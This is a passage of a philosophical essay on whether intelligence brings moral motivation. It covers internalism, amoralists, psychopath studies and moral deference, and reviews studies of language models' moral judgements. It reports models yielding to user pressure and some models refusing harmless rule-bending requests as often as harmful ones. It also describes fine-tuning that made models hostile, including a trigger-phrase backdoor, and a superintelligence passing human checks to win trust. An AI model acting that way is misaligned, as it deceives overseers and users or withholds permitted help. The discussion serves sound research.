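| Belief alone never motivates | Anti-Humeans | The argument survives |

The most promising way to defend the argument is therefore to show that Hume was wrong about belief. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to do this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a woman learns that her neighbour is ill and has no food. She concludes that she ought to go shopping for him, and then she wants to go. Nagel would agree that she has a desire when she sets off. But he thinks a judgement can produce a desire, so her desire doesn't show that her judgement depended on an earlier desire.

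Brain research has not settled this. May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that even if desires come before every normal action, this leaves open whether they must also come before beliefs about what one ought to do. A Humean can always suggest that the woman already wanted to help people in trouble, or to do what is right, and it is hard to think of an observation that would rule this out.

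Michael Smith argued for a link between moral judgement and motivation in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his example, a woman plans to vote for a libertarian party until a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for them. Externalists can say that she always had a general desire to do what is right, and that the friend only changed her belief about what that is. Smith replies that good people care directly about things like honesty and other people's welfare, and that caring about them only because they are right is a moral fetish.

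Smith's reply seems too harsh. A person who is unsure how to vote can sensibly want to do whatever turns out to be right and also care about the poor. His example also concerns good people, who already have good motives, so it gives little reason to think that moral judgement would move a mind without such motives.

### The professor who does not care

A professor of ethics might give a hospital excellent advice on treating dying patients and also steal from her elderly aunt. She agrees that the stealing is wrong, can explain exactly why, and feels no reluctance to do it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as apparently rational and strong-willed, which distinguishes her from someone who drinks too much and regrets it.

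If the professor really judges that stealing is wrong, the third premise is false. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also point to everyday cases, including depression. A charity worker who becomes severely depressed may stop caring about a famine that used to keep her awake, but it would be odd to say she no longer believes she ought to help.

Many internalists respond by weakening their view to conditional internalism, which holds that a moral judgement motivates anyone who meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This explains well how depressed people can make moral judgements without being motivated by them. But a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal by human standards, and it might not be practically rational either, if that takes more than skill in reaching one's goals. So we can't tell from conditional internalism whether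 its moral judgements would motivate it.

Strong internalists keep the third premise without any conditions and deny that the professor sincerely judges stealing to be wrong. The English philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use moral words in inverted commas. When she says that stealing is "wrong", she means that other people call it wrong. Another suggestion is that she lacks the concept of wrongness, as a man blind from birth might learn to say which fruits are red without fully grasping redness.

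Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and shows that it does not limit what a machine might do. If nothing counts as a moral judgement unless it motivates, we can't say that the professor judges stealing to be wrong, but her aunt still loses the money. In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement.

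This reply also shows that the argument uses "know" in two senses. The professor knows moral truths in that she gives true answers and good reasons. We would expect great intelligence to bring that kind of knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee motivation. Strong internalists mean something more by a moral judgement, which does guarantee motivation, but we can't assume that intelligence alone will produce it.

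A realist could answer that the professor fails to understand something. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp how bad it is for the aunt to be robbed and frightened in her old age without being moved by it. A superintelligence would understand things better than we do, so it should understand this too. This is a good answer if full understanding produces the motive. But a person may need the motive first to understand, in which case a mind could be superb at everything else and never fully grasp how bad the robbery is.

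The argument has another weakness. Even if a superintelligence makes sincere moral judgements, internalism guarantees only some motivation to act on them, and stronger desires can outweigh it. Suppose a machine minds breaking a duty as much as it minds losing a million paperclips. It will keep a promise if breaking it would gain only a few paperclips, but it will break one to make a billion.

Bostrom thought the orthogonality thesis could survive in three ways even if Hume was wrong about motivation. The first was that an agent's other desires could override its moral beliefs. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher said Bostrom had argued too hastily for all three. Danaher thinks that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate very strongly, since a moral belief gives someone a decisive reason to act. But a smoker can have a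 decisive reason to quit without having a strong motive to do so, so overriding desires remain Bostrom's best answer.

Danaher has a better case against the other two, a highly intelligent mind without motivating beliefs and one too alien to have beliefs. He points out that planning requires accurate beliefs, so it is odd to separate intelligence from having them. A machine could be brilliant at engineering and know no ethics, but a superintelligence is by definition better than people in almost every domain, presumably including ethics. He also complains that Bostrom's remark about alien minds mostly restates the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom says the thesis would hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any goal, which is close to what Bostrom needs to show.

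### Does reason itself require morality?

Some philosophers think the professor and the paperclip maker are making a mistake in reasoning. If so, a mind that reasoned perfectly would correct the mistake, whatever it wanted at first.

Kant, the most famous of them, argues in the last part of the *Groundwork* that a rational being deciding what to do has to think of itself as free, and not as driven by whichever impulse is strongest. He thinks a free will still needs a law, or its choices would be random, and that this law can't come from its desires. The only law left, in his view, is to act on principles that one could want everyone to act on. He also thinks that recognising this law produces a feeling of respect, which can move people without any earlier desire to be good. About 19 per cent of philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured a Kantian account of practical reason, compared with about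 31 per cent for a Humean one.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to get a similar result from less in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts from what any agent must accept simply because it acts:

1. The agent acts for some purpose that it considers good.
2. It cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. It must therefore consider its own freedom and well-being necessary goods.
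4. It must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to interfere with them.
5. It has to base this claim on the fact that it is an agent with purposes.
6. It must therefore accept that all other agents with purposes have the same right.

A superintelligence that killed people to make paperclips would contradict itself, because it would deny them a right that it has to claim for itself. It should be very good at finding such contradictions.

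Most critics attack the fourth step. Two shipwrecked sailors may need the same plank to stay afloat. Each will fight for it, but neither has to think that the other is wrong to fight too. A paperclip maker could likewise try to stop people from pressing its off switch without claiming that they had a duty to leave it alone. Gewirth's defenders say that an agent can't consistently regard something as necessary and accept that others are permitted to take it. The sailors' example suggests that it can, because "I must have this" can express determination without making a demand that others are supposed to recognise.

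Christine Korsgaard, whose argument about valuing one's own humanity we discussed with Caligula, makes another argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She says that a movement counts as a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, not just from an impulse inside him. She argues that a person needs principles to be unified in this way, and that these must ultimately be moral. Someone who acts badly is therefore, in her view, defective as an agent, just as a leaky house is defective as a house.

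She has to explain why a disciplined tyrant seems so unified. Following Plato, she says that a single obsession has taken him over and suppressed the rest of him. That may be true of human tyrants, but a machine with only one final goal has nothing else to suppress, so it is harder to see what it lacks.

David Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that an agent must have the aim that leads to morality. Someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks that aim. To persuade him, Korsgaard needs to give him a reason to be an agent, and the definition of "agent" doesn't provide one.

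Her defenders answer that nobody can make this choice, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating and so is already an agent. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. If a kidnapper forces a man to play chess for the rest of his life, the man may still see no point in trying to checkmate his opponent.

I think Enoch's objection matters even more for machines than for people. People ask whether they have good reason to do what they want, so Korsgaard can say that they have already committed themselves to her standard. A paperclip maker might never ask. We could then refuse to call it an agent, just as strong internalists refuse to say that it makes moral judgements, but this wouldn't change what it does.

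If one of these arguments worked, it would still matter, because it would show that an immoral superintelligence was irrational. A mind that cared about keeping all its aims consistent might then reform itself. But we would also need to know that a superintelligence would care about this, since it could be good at detecting inconsistencies and still leave some alone when they didn't get in its way.

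### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the closest thing to real amoralists that psychologists have been able to study. Researchers usually identify them with a checklist of traits such as lack of guilt, lack of empathy, lying and impulsiveness. They fill it in from an interview and official records. Many people with high scores have committed serious crimes and show no remorse.

In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair gave Turiel's test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not distinguish moral breaches, such as hitting, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most four-year-olds seem to make this distinction. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

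Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not really understand moral wrongs. If so, internalists could say that these men are not amoralists, because they lack the knowledge that is supposed to motivate them. But Blair had expected the psychopaths to say that hitting was all right with permission. Instead, they said that everything was wrong, even talking in class. He suggested that they wanted to seem reformed, and men hoping to leave a secure hospital have good reason to condemn every breach, whether or not they can tell moral breaches from conventional ones.

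In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the test that made this strategy useless. They told 109 prisoners that other people had rated exactly half of the listed acts as wrong even without rules against them, and asked the prisoners to pick out that half. A prisoner who condemned everything would do no better than chance. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though IQ and some components of psychopathy helped explain the results. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

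This study is much larger than Blair's and better tests the ability to tell the two kinds of wrong apart. But the prisoners' task was to match other people's ratings. A prisoner could do that perfectly while using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, as a visitor can learn which foods a religion forbids without believing in it. The study therefore doesn't settle, for a strong internalist, whether psychopaths make sincere moral judgements.

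In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas, including versions of the runaway train, to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record, and asked for their own verdicts. All three groups showed much the same pattern, and were less willing to approve of harming someone directly than at a distance.

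The title claims more than the dilemmas can show. Philosophers disagree about the right answers, so the psychopaths' answers show that they judge as others do, which is not quite the same as knowing right from wrong. The study included only 14 psychopaths, and it measured their judgements, not whether they cared about right and wrong. The evidence that they don't care comes from their diagnosis and their crimes. Some other studies have found that psychopaths are more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. When Julia Marshall and colleagues combined the research in 2018, they found that psychopathy was only weakly associated with differences in moral judgement.

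Psychopaths care far less than most people about hurting others, yet their moral verdicts are only slightly unusual. This is fairly good evidence that someone can know moral truths, in the ordinary sense of giving the right answers, without caring much about them. It doesn't refute strong internalism, since a psychopath might feel a faint reluctance that his other desires easily overcome. But a parole board that asked him whether it is wrong to rob pensioners would learn very little about what he will do after his release, even though he would probably give the right answer.

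## Do more capable language models judge moral questions better?

We learn little about a language model from its correct answers to moral questions, just as a parole board learns little from a psychopath's. But language models are useful for research because companies release them in sizes that differ by a factor of several thousand, and researchers can put the same questions to all of them. If ability improves moral judgement, some improvement should be visible across that range.

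A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models usually do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so researchers use size as a rough measure of ability. But a well-trained new model can outperform an older one several times its size.

### Ten thousand car crashes

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 configurations of language models, ranging from 270 million to a trillion parameters. Each had to decide whom a driverless car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, had already collected 40 million decisions on dilemmas like these from people around the world.

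Takemoto generated 10,000 crashes that differed in nine ways, such as whether the possible victims were young or old, rich or poor, fit or fat, human beings or pets, and how many there were. For each factor, he calculated how much it changed a model's choices. If a model saves a group 70 per cent of the time when its members are young and 30 per cent of the time when they are old, its score for age is 0.4. This gives nine scores for each model (*m*) and nine for the human participants as a whole (*h*). The distance between them is

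*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

A model with a distance of zero would give every factor exactly the weight that people give it on average.

Larger models' judgments were closer to people's. The distance was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer. On Takemoto's fitted equation, such reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 per cent for a model with a billion parameters, but only 9 per cent for one with 100 billion.

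A model that agrees more closely with people is not necessarily a better judge. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to save high-status people before low-status people, and fit people before fat people. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that driverless cars must not choose between victims by personal features such as age or sex. A model that followed this rule would be further from the human average than one that shared the participants' preferences. Takemoto says that the distance measures agreement with these participants, who were mostly from Western countries, and not with a universal moral standard.

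Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Takemoto gave every model the same prompt, so some of the gain from size might come from larger models handling that format better.

### High marks on Kohlberg's scale

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, scored models' reasons rather than their choices. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, and sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning.

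| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The top two stages of moral reasoning accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but size explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Even the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, averaged 5.17, a higher score than most adults get.

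The scale more likely measures the wrong thing in models. Fluent people have an advantage on Kohlberg's scale, and language models are extremely fluent. Developers also train them to give answers that reviewers approve of, and reviewers tend to approve of talk about rights, dignity and fairness. Kasat and colleagues call the result "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models learned to talk like mature moral thinkers without going through the development that such talk normally reflects. They admit that their argument may be partly circular, since the highest stages closely resemble what developers train for. The scorers were also language models, trained in much the same way, and no human checked their scores.

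Two other findings seem to support the charge of ventriloquism. First, each model reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma, whereas people vary. Kasat and colleagues think that a system that responds so uniformly is not really reasoning about the problem. But a person with settled principles would also give the same kind of reason each time, and Kohlberg expected people to be fairly consistent across dilemmas.

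The second is that some models chose acts that did not fit their stated reasons. A model might argue from everyone's equal right to life and then recommend whatever the neighbours would approve of. If the mismatch is real, it is a serious fault, because the stated reasons are not guiding the choice. It was largest in some medium-sized models and smallest in the largest models trained to reason at length, which is some evidence that ability helps. However, the researchers found the mismatch by assigning both acts and reasons to Kohlberg's stages, which apply only to reasons.

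### Giving way under pressure

Someone with good moral judgement should not abandon a correct verdict merely because someone else keeps saying it is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested this with 23 vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. A model might see a picture about refugees and judge that it is wrong to take their children away. A simulated user would then tell it up to five times that it was mistaken, without giving a good reason.

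Larger models yielded more often than smaller ones in some model families and less often in others. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models in four families changed their verdict, averaged over three kinds of moral question.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72% (3 billion parameters) | 88% (32 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 78% (4 billion) | 90% (27 billion) |
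| InternVL3 | 51% (2 billion) | 14% (38 billion) |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 97% (7 billion) | 17% (34 billion) |

Liu and colleagues suggest that greater capacity can make a model more likely to say what pleases the user. This may have happened with Qwen and Gemma, but the other two families show that greater capacity doesn't always have this effect. How each company trained its models probably matters more than size. Models within a family can also differ in more than size. The largest LLaVA model, for example, is built on a different language model from the smaller ones.

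Other kinds of pressure showed no simple pattern either. When the researchers added a made-up cultural or legal justification to the question, the larger models in a family were often about as easy to mislead as the smaller ones. This resembles the finding that more intelligent students are no less biased towards their own side, although a model that gives way adopts someone else's opinion rather than defending its own.

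The same model can also give different verdicts in different languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages. In one test, native speakers of each language wrote the dilemmas and chose the answers, so translation could not distort the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with these speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

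Guessing between two acts would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.32 suggests that the models had trouble with the task itself. It does not show that they understand English speakers' morality and reject that of Hindi speakers. Still, a person who speaks both languages well would probably not lose so much moral insight by switching between them. A model's apparent moral judgement therefore depends partly on how much text it was trained on in the language of the question. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, but a newer one with 27 billion did best on average.

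### Size or training?

These tests may partly measure how well a model has learned which moral answers its developers want, and better questions alone would not solve this problem. Developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and give acceptable answers, including to moral questions. Larger models are better at learning almost anything, so they should also be better at learning which answers are acceptable.

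Takemoto's result is what we would expect if more capable models recognize moral truths better, but also if they merely learn their trainers' opinions more accurately. Suppose slaveholders in Virginia in 1850 had trained a small model and a large one, rewarding both for defending slavery. The large one would probably have defended it more consistently and with better arguments. A researcher who measured each model's distance from the slaveholders' average opinion would have found the large one closer.

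A fairer test would compare the moral judgements of base models of different sizes, trained on the same text and not yet taught which answers to give. This is hard because base models often continue a question instead of answering it, which is why Takemoto mostly left them out. The test would still not remove the influence of human opinion, since the training text is full of it.

One result suggests how much the later training matters. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes a test of whether models' preferences are coherent. He and his colleagues took statements that a model might care about and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from the least of some good or bad thing to the most. If a model with coherent values prefers saving ten lives to some other outcome, it should prefer saving a hundred lives to that outcome at least as strongly.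 GLM 4.5 Base, the only base model whose score Lazar gives, scored 10 per cent for coherence, while the best fully trained models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. GLM 4.5 Base is a large model, so size alone apparently did not give it coherent preferences, although its difficulty in answering questions could have hidden them.

Models of similar ability can also behave very differently. Lazar and his colleagues asked models for help getting round rules, some of which were unjust or absurd and could be broken without harming anyone. OpenAI's GPT models refused at almost the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of rule apart. Lazar thinks these differences come from how the companies trained their models, not from limits on what the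 models can understand. This seems right, since a model that can explain why a rule is absurd is clever enough to see that breaking it may be harmless.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities ask what it would take to show that a model judges well. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The shopkeeper in Hills's example gives correct change only on someone else's instructions, and so performs well without showing competence.

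The main obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Models have read the standard dilemmas and much of the philosophy written about them, so a good answer may be an imitation of good reasoning. Haas and colleagues recommend new cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. The UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, mentions one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother, which could happen if he were infertile and his own father donated the sperm. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn this as incest, although no relatives had sex.

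Haas and colleagues also propose changing one detail of a case at a time. A lie to one's wife becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. A competent model should change its verdict in the first case and keep it in the second. This test has an advantage over measuring how far a model's verdicts are from the average person's, because a researcher can often tell which details matter without knowing the right answer to the dilemma. It is less useful where people disagree about what matters, and they accept that models used around the world will need tests suited to different cultures.

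Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, does not think current models have moral competence. Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic. Their paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examines *MoReBench* (2025), a test on which models had done rather badly. Philosophers had listed what a good answer to each dilemma should include, but the models had been asked to discuss the dilemma rather than list considerations. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task.

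| | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for the model's discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models (3–8 billion parameters) | 81–86% | 54–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 84–89% | 68–72% |

The small models were nearly as good as the large ones at listing what mattered, but clearly worse at discussing it. This suggests that even a small model can know most of the considerations that bear on a dilemma, and that greater ability or better training helps more with combining them than with identifying them. The result also fits the idea that people of modest intelligence can grasp simple moral reasons but struggle to combine many of them.

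The comparison has weaknesses. A long list can include most of the philosophers' points without showing which ones matter most, and a language model did the marking. Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria that it considered too specific. The average score for discussion then rose to about 89 per cent, and a model with only 4 billion parameters scored within a point of GPT-5.4. Either small models discuss dilemmas almost as well as large ones, or the new criteria were too easy to show the difference.

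Irrelevant detail separates weak models from strong ones more clearly. Lazar reports a test with 1,000 cases in which researchers buried the moral problem in distracting material. The capable models still found the same morally relevant features, while a model with half a billion parameters was completely confused. More capable models therefore have a real advantage in noticing what matters, though not in deciding what to do about it, and this holds whether or not their moral opinions are true. The newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones, which may do better.

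### Six thousand pieces of bad code

If training gives a model its moral outlook, further training should be able to take it away. Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident how easily this can happen, and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, by training it a little further on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw that the reply did not mention.

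The researchers then asked the model other questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions they had selected were hostile or harmful, as were about 6 per cent of its answers to a broader set. It said that AI should enslave humans, expressed admiration for leading Nazis and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions.

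Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws themselves were therefore not the cause. The model seems to have learned to behave like an assistant who would secretly harm the person it was helping, and such a character would probably have other unpleasant opinions too.

In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the user's message included a particular phrase. The resulting model was often hostile when a question contained the phrase and almost never otherwise. A single model, with the same knowledge throughout, could therefore express two very different sets of values.

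More capable models were not safer. Betley and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, gave such answers up to about half the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and other harmful advice, and saw the effect even in a small model with half a billion parameters. Some of their models gave harmful answers 40 per cent of the time, yet 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. Coherence is a low standard of ability, but confusion was clearly not what made these models hostile.

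This supports a practical version of the orthogonality thesis, since a small amount of training changed the values a model expressed while leaving much of its ability intact. It does not show that a model can have any possible final goal. A model that answers kindly four times out of five and viciously otherwise does not obviously have a stable goal.

The way the change spread also suggests that a model's values are connected, since training a model to write bad code would not otherwise have changed its opinion of the Nazis. Heylighen argued that language models absorb human values from human writing, and these experiments partly support this. But human writing also describes villains, and a model that has learned to predict their words can learn to talk like them. The connection between values can also make the change easier to undo. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred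 good examples were enough to restore a model's ordinary behaviour.

The same researchers studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After harmful training, one sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character. Like the ethics professor who steals from her aunt, it could apparently still recognise bad conduct as bad. If so, the training changed how the model used its moral knowledge but left much of that knowledge in place. However, a few remarks in a model's written reasoning are weak evidence of its moral knowledge.

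## Can a less intelligent mind learn moral truth by trusting a more intelligent one?

Most people who know that the universe is expanding could not prove it, but they trust astronomers. Perhaps people can learn hard moral truths in the same way. Someone who could not work out how much nuclear waste a country may leave to people born a thousand years from now might still learn the answer from a philosopher or a superintelligence that had worked it out. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it.

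The porter can learn moral truths this way only if some minds judge moral questions better than he does and he can tell which ones they are. The second condition is much harder to meet.

### Singer's case for moral experts

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers denied that anyone could be an expert on morality. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Gilbert Ryle argued that a person cannot forget the difference between right and wrong the way he might forget Latin, but can only stop caring about it. He concluded that grasping this difference is not really a kind of knowledge, and that being honest therefore does not make a man an expert at anything.

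Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that Ryle had picked easy examples. Being honest or charitable is fairly simple for anyone who cares about it, but the two can conflict. If a wealthy man overpays me, should I tell him, or give the extra money to famine relief? Caring about both honesty and charity does not answer this, and plenty of well-meaning people have done harm because they thought badly.

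Singer then describes what good moral thinking involves. Someone deciding whether to eat meat needs to find out how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and kill them, and how giving up meat would affect people's health and the world's food supply. She must decide which facts matter and combine them with her moral views, while guarding against bias from her liking for meat. Singer thinks that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone without these advantages.

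Singer's expert needs training and leisure, which Locke's dairy-maid lacked, but not exceptional intelligence. Intelligence would presumably help with most of the expert's work, though perhaps not with resisting bias. Even a "soundly based" conclusion may be false if the expert started from a bad premise.

In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) supports Singer with an argument about ordinary decisions. A woman deciding how much to give to charity may spend weeks reading, thinking and talking to friends because she expects this to make her more likely to get the answer right. If she is correct, moral philosophers, who do the same for years and also face objections from trained colleagues, should be more reliable than the average person.

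But the woman has two advantages over someone who trusts a philosopher. Her later self will probably share her basic values, and it will be able to see the reasons for its answer. Philosophers' verdicts also depended on the order of the cases about as much as other people's did, so their advantage may be small. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common arguments against moral expertise but is still sceptical of it, because he thinks moral theories rest on a common-sense morality that ordinary people already know.

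### Why deference seems odd

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert interview the Princeton philosopher. She compares two men who defer to their wives. One is driving and thinks he should turn right, but turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, and nobody finds this strange. The other knows all about factory farming and still thinks that eating meat is fine, so it seems strange when he becomes a vegetarian because his wife has told him it is wrong.

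Not all moral deference is odd. A student may believe a historian who says that one Nazi was worse than the others, because the historian knows what each of them did. McGrath calls this impure deference. People in a quarrel may also sensibly ask a stranger which of them is being unfair, because they know their own judgement is biased. The vegetarian has all the facts and no special reason to distrust himself, but he adopts his wife's verdict simply because he thinks she judges better. McGrath calls this pure moral deference.

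If there were no moral truths, it would be easy to explain why moral deference seems odd. It would be like a man deciding that he enjoys olives because his wife does. But McGrath is a realist, and she thinks the oddness can be explained in other ways. She holds that nothing is wrong in principle with moral deference and that people can gain knowledge from it.

One such explanation is that the vegetarian knows that eating meat is wrong but does not understand why. Like Hills's Eleanor, he could not say whether the same applies to fish. This is a real loss, but not a good reason to refuse to defer if the alternative is to be wrong. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch describes a man who usually supports his country's wars when they begin and later decides that they were unjust. His friend opposes them from the start. Enoch thinks that when the next war approaches, the man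 ought to trust his friend. If he insists on using his own judgement, he puts his independence above the lives of the people his country may kill.

Deference also looks odd when people ought to be able to see the answer for themselves. McGrath points out that if two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to rely on the other to know the weather. We tend to assume that any adult can judge moral questions, so the vegetarian seems to be neglecting an ability he has.

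If that is right, deference should seem less odd when one person clearly judges much better than another. Suppose the porter's father leaves him a house and nothing to his brother, who nursed the old man for six years. The porter knows all this but cannot decide how to weigh his father's wishes against what his brother has done. He asks an aunt whom he has always found fair, and she says he should give his brother half. He could take her word for it without shame. All of us might be able to defer to a superintelligence in the same way, if we had as good a reason to trust it as he has to trust his aunt.

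### Checking a moral expert

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions without knowing any meteorology. If she says it will rain on Thursday, we can look outside on Thursday. McGrath argues in a 2011 paper that we have no such independent check on a moral expert. We can compare the expert's verdicts with our own, but we hoped to improve on our own judgement by consulting the expert.

It is unclear what qualities to look for in a moral expert. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory is true. If utilitarians are right, for instance, an expert has to be good at estimating how acts affect everyone's welfare. If Iris Murdoch was right, patient attention to particular people matters more.

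The lack of a check doesn't mean we should trust ourselves instead, since we can't independently check our own judgement either. McGrath thinks this is why widespread disagreement with our moral views should worry us, as Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* before challenging her.

A check does not have to be fully independent to be useful. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If she and an adviser make their mistakes independently, the chance that they agree on a question is

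(chance that both are right) + (chance that both are wrong)

For an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time, this is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. The table compares this adviser with two others, using invented numbers.

| Adviser | How often the adviser is right | How often the adviser agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent, with independent mistakes | 95% | 68% |
| No better than she is, with independent mistakes | 70% | 58% |
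| A flatterer who repeats her own opinions | 70% | 100% |

She could probably tell the first adviser from the second by how often each agreed with her over a few hundred questions. But if she chose whoever agreed with her most, she would choose the flatterer and learn nothing. This is a serious danger with language models, some of which change their verdicts when a user keeps objecting. The method also fails on questions so hard that she is right only half the time, because an excellent adviser and a useless one would both agree with her half the time.

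She therefore has to look for signs of good judgement that she can recognise, and hope that they carry over to the hard questions. One such sign is consistency. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a lecture on how moral philosophy has changed since 1969, describes much of his own work as an attempt to show that people's moral beliefs conflict. Most of us think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but we don't condemn people who fail to save children abroad at a similar cost. Singer admits that someone could resolve this conflict by deciding that letting the child drown is all right. An adviser who contradicts himself has made a mistake somewhere, but he could be consistent and still have terrible values, like Gibbard's Caligula. A less able listener may also miss contradictions, or think she has found one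 when the adviser has drawn a sensible distinction.

A less intelligent person can also check an adviser's facts. If the adviser keeps making false predictions about what policies will do, she should trust him less about which ones to adopt. But an accurate adviser may still have bad values. The German doctors who chose patients for the gas chambers knew those patients would be killed, and a superintelligent AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make excellent predictions.

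Sometimes the adviser can explain the reasons for the advice. People can often follow an argument that they could never have thought of, and once the porter sees why he should share the house, he no longer needs to defer to his aunt. But someone who can follow an argument may still miss a flaw in it, and a much cleverer mind might produce a convincing case for either side. Courts deal with a similar problem by giving each side an advocate, which works fairly well if the advocates are about equally able and don't share the same mistake. Other arguments may be too long for the listener to follow.

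Easy cases are a useful test of an adviser's judgement. Someone who sees nothing wrong with locking a frightened boy in a cold store should not be trusted on harder questions, such as those in population ethics. But a swindler could pass the test by giving the answers people expect, and a good adviser might fail it if the people testing him are wrong. If a visitor had told Virginian planters in 1800 that nobody could rightfully own another person, many of them would have thought he had got an easy question wrong.

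Some philosophers suggest judging an adviser by what happens to people who take the advice. If a woman apologises to her brother because a friend told her she should, and she and her brother are both happier a year later, she has some reason to think her friend judges well. This test works best for quarrels among people she knows. It works badly when doing right leaves people worse off, as it did planters who freed the people they enslaved, and we cannot use it to check whether we are treating people in the distant future fairly.

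These checks are worth making because a careless or ignorant adviser will often fail them. They give much less protection against a superintelligence that wants our trust for its own purposes, since it could learn what we check and make sure it passes.

### Whom people trust

In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people treat intelligence itself as a sign of morality. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In one, 695 people read that experts had rated an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected the more intelligent man or machine to be more moral.

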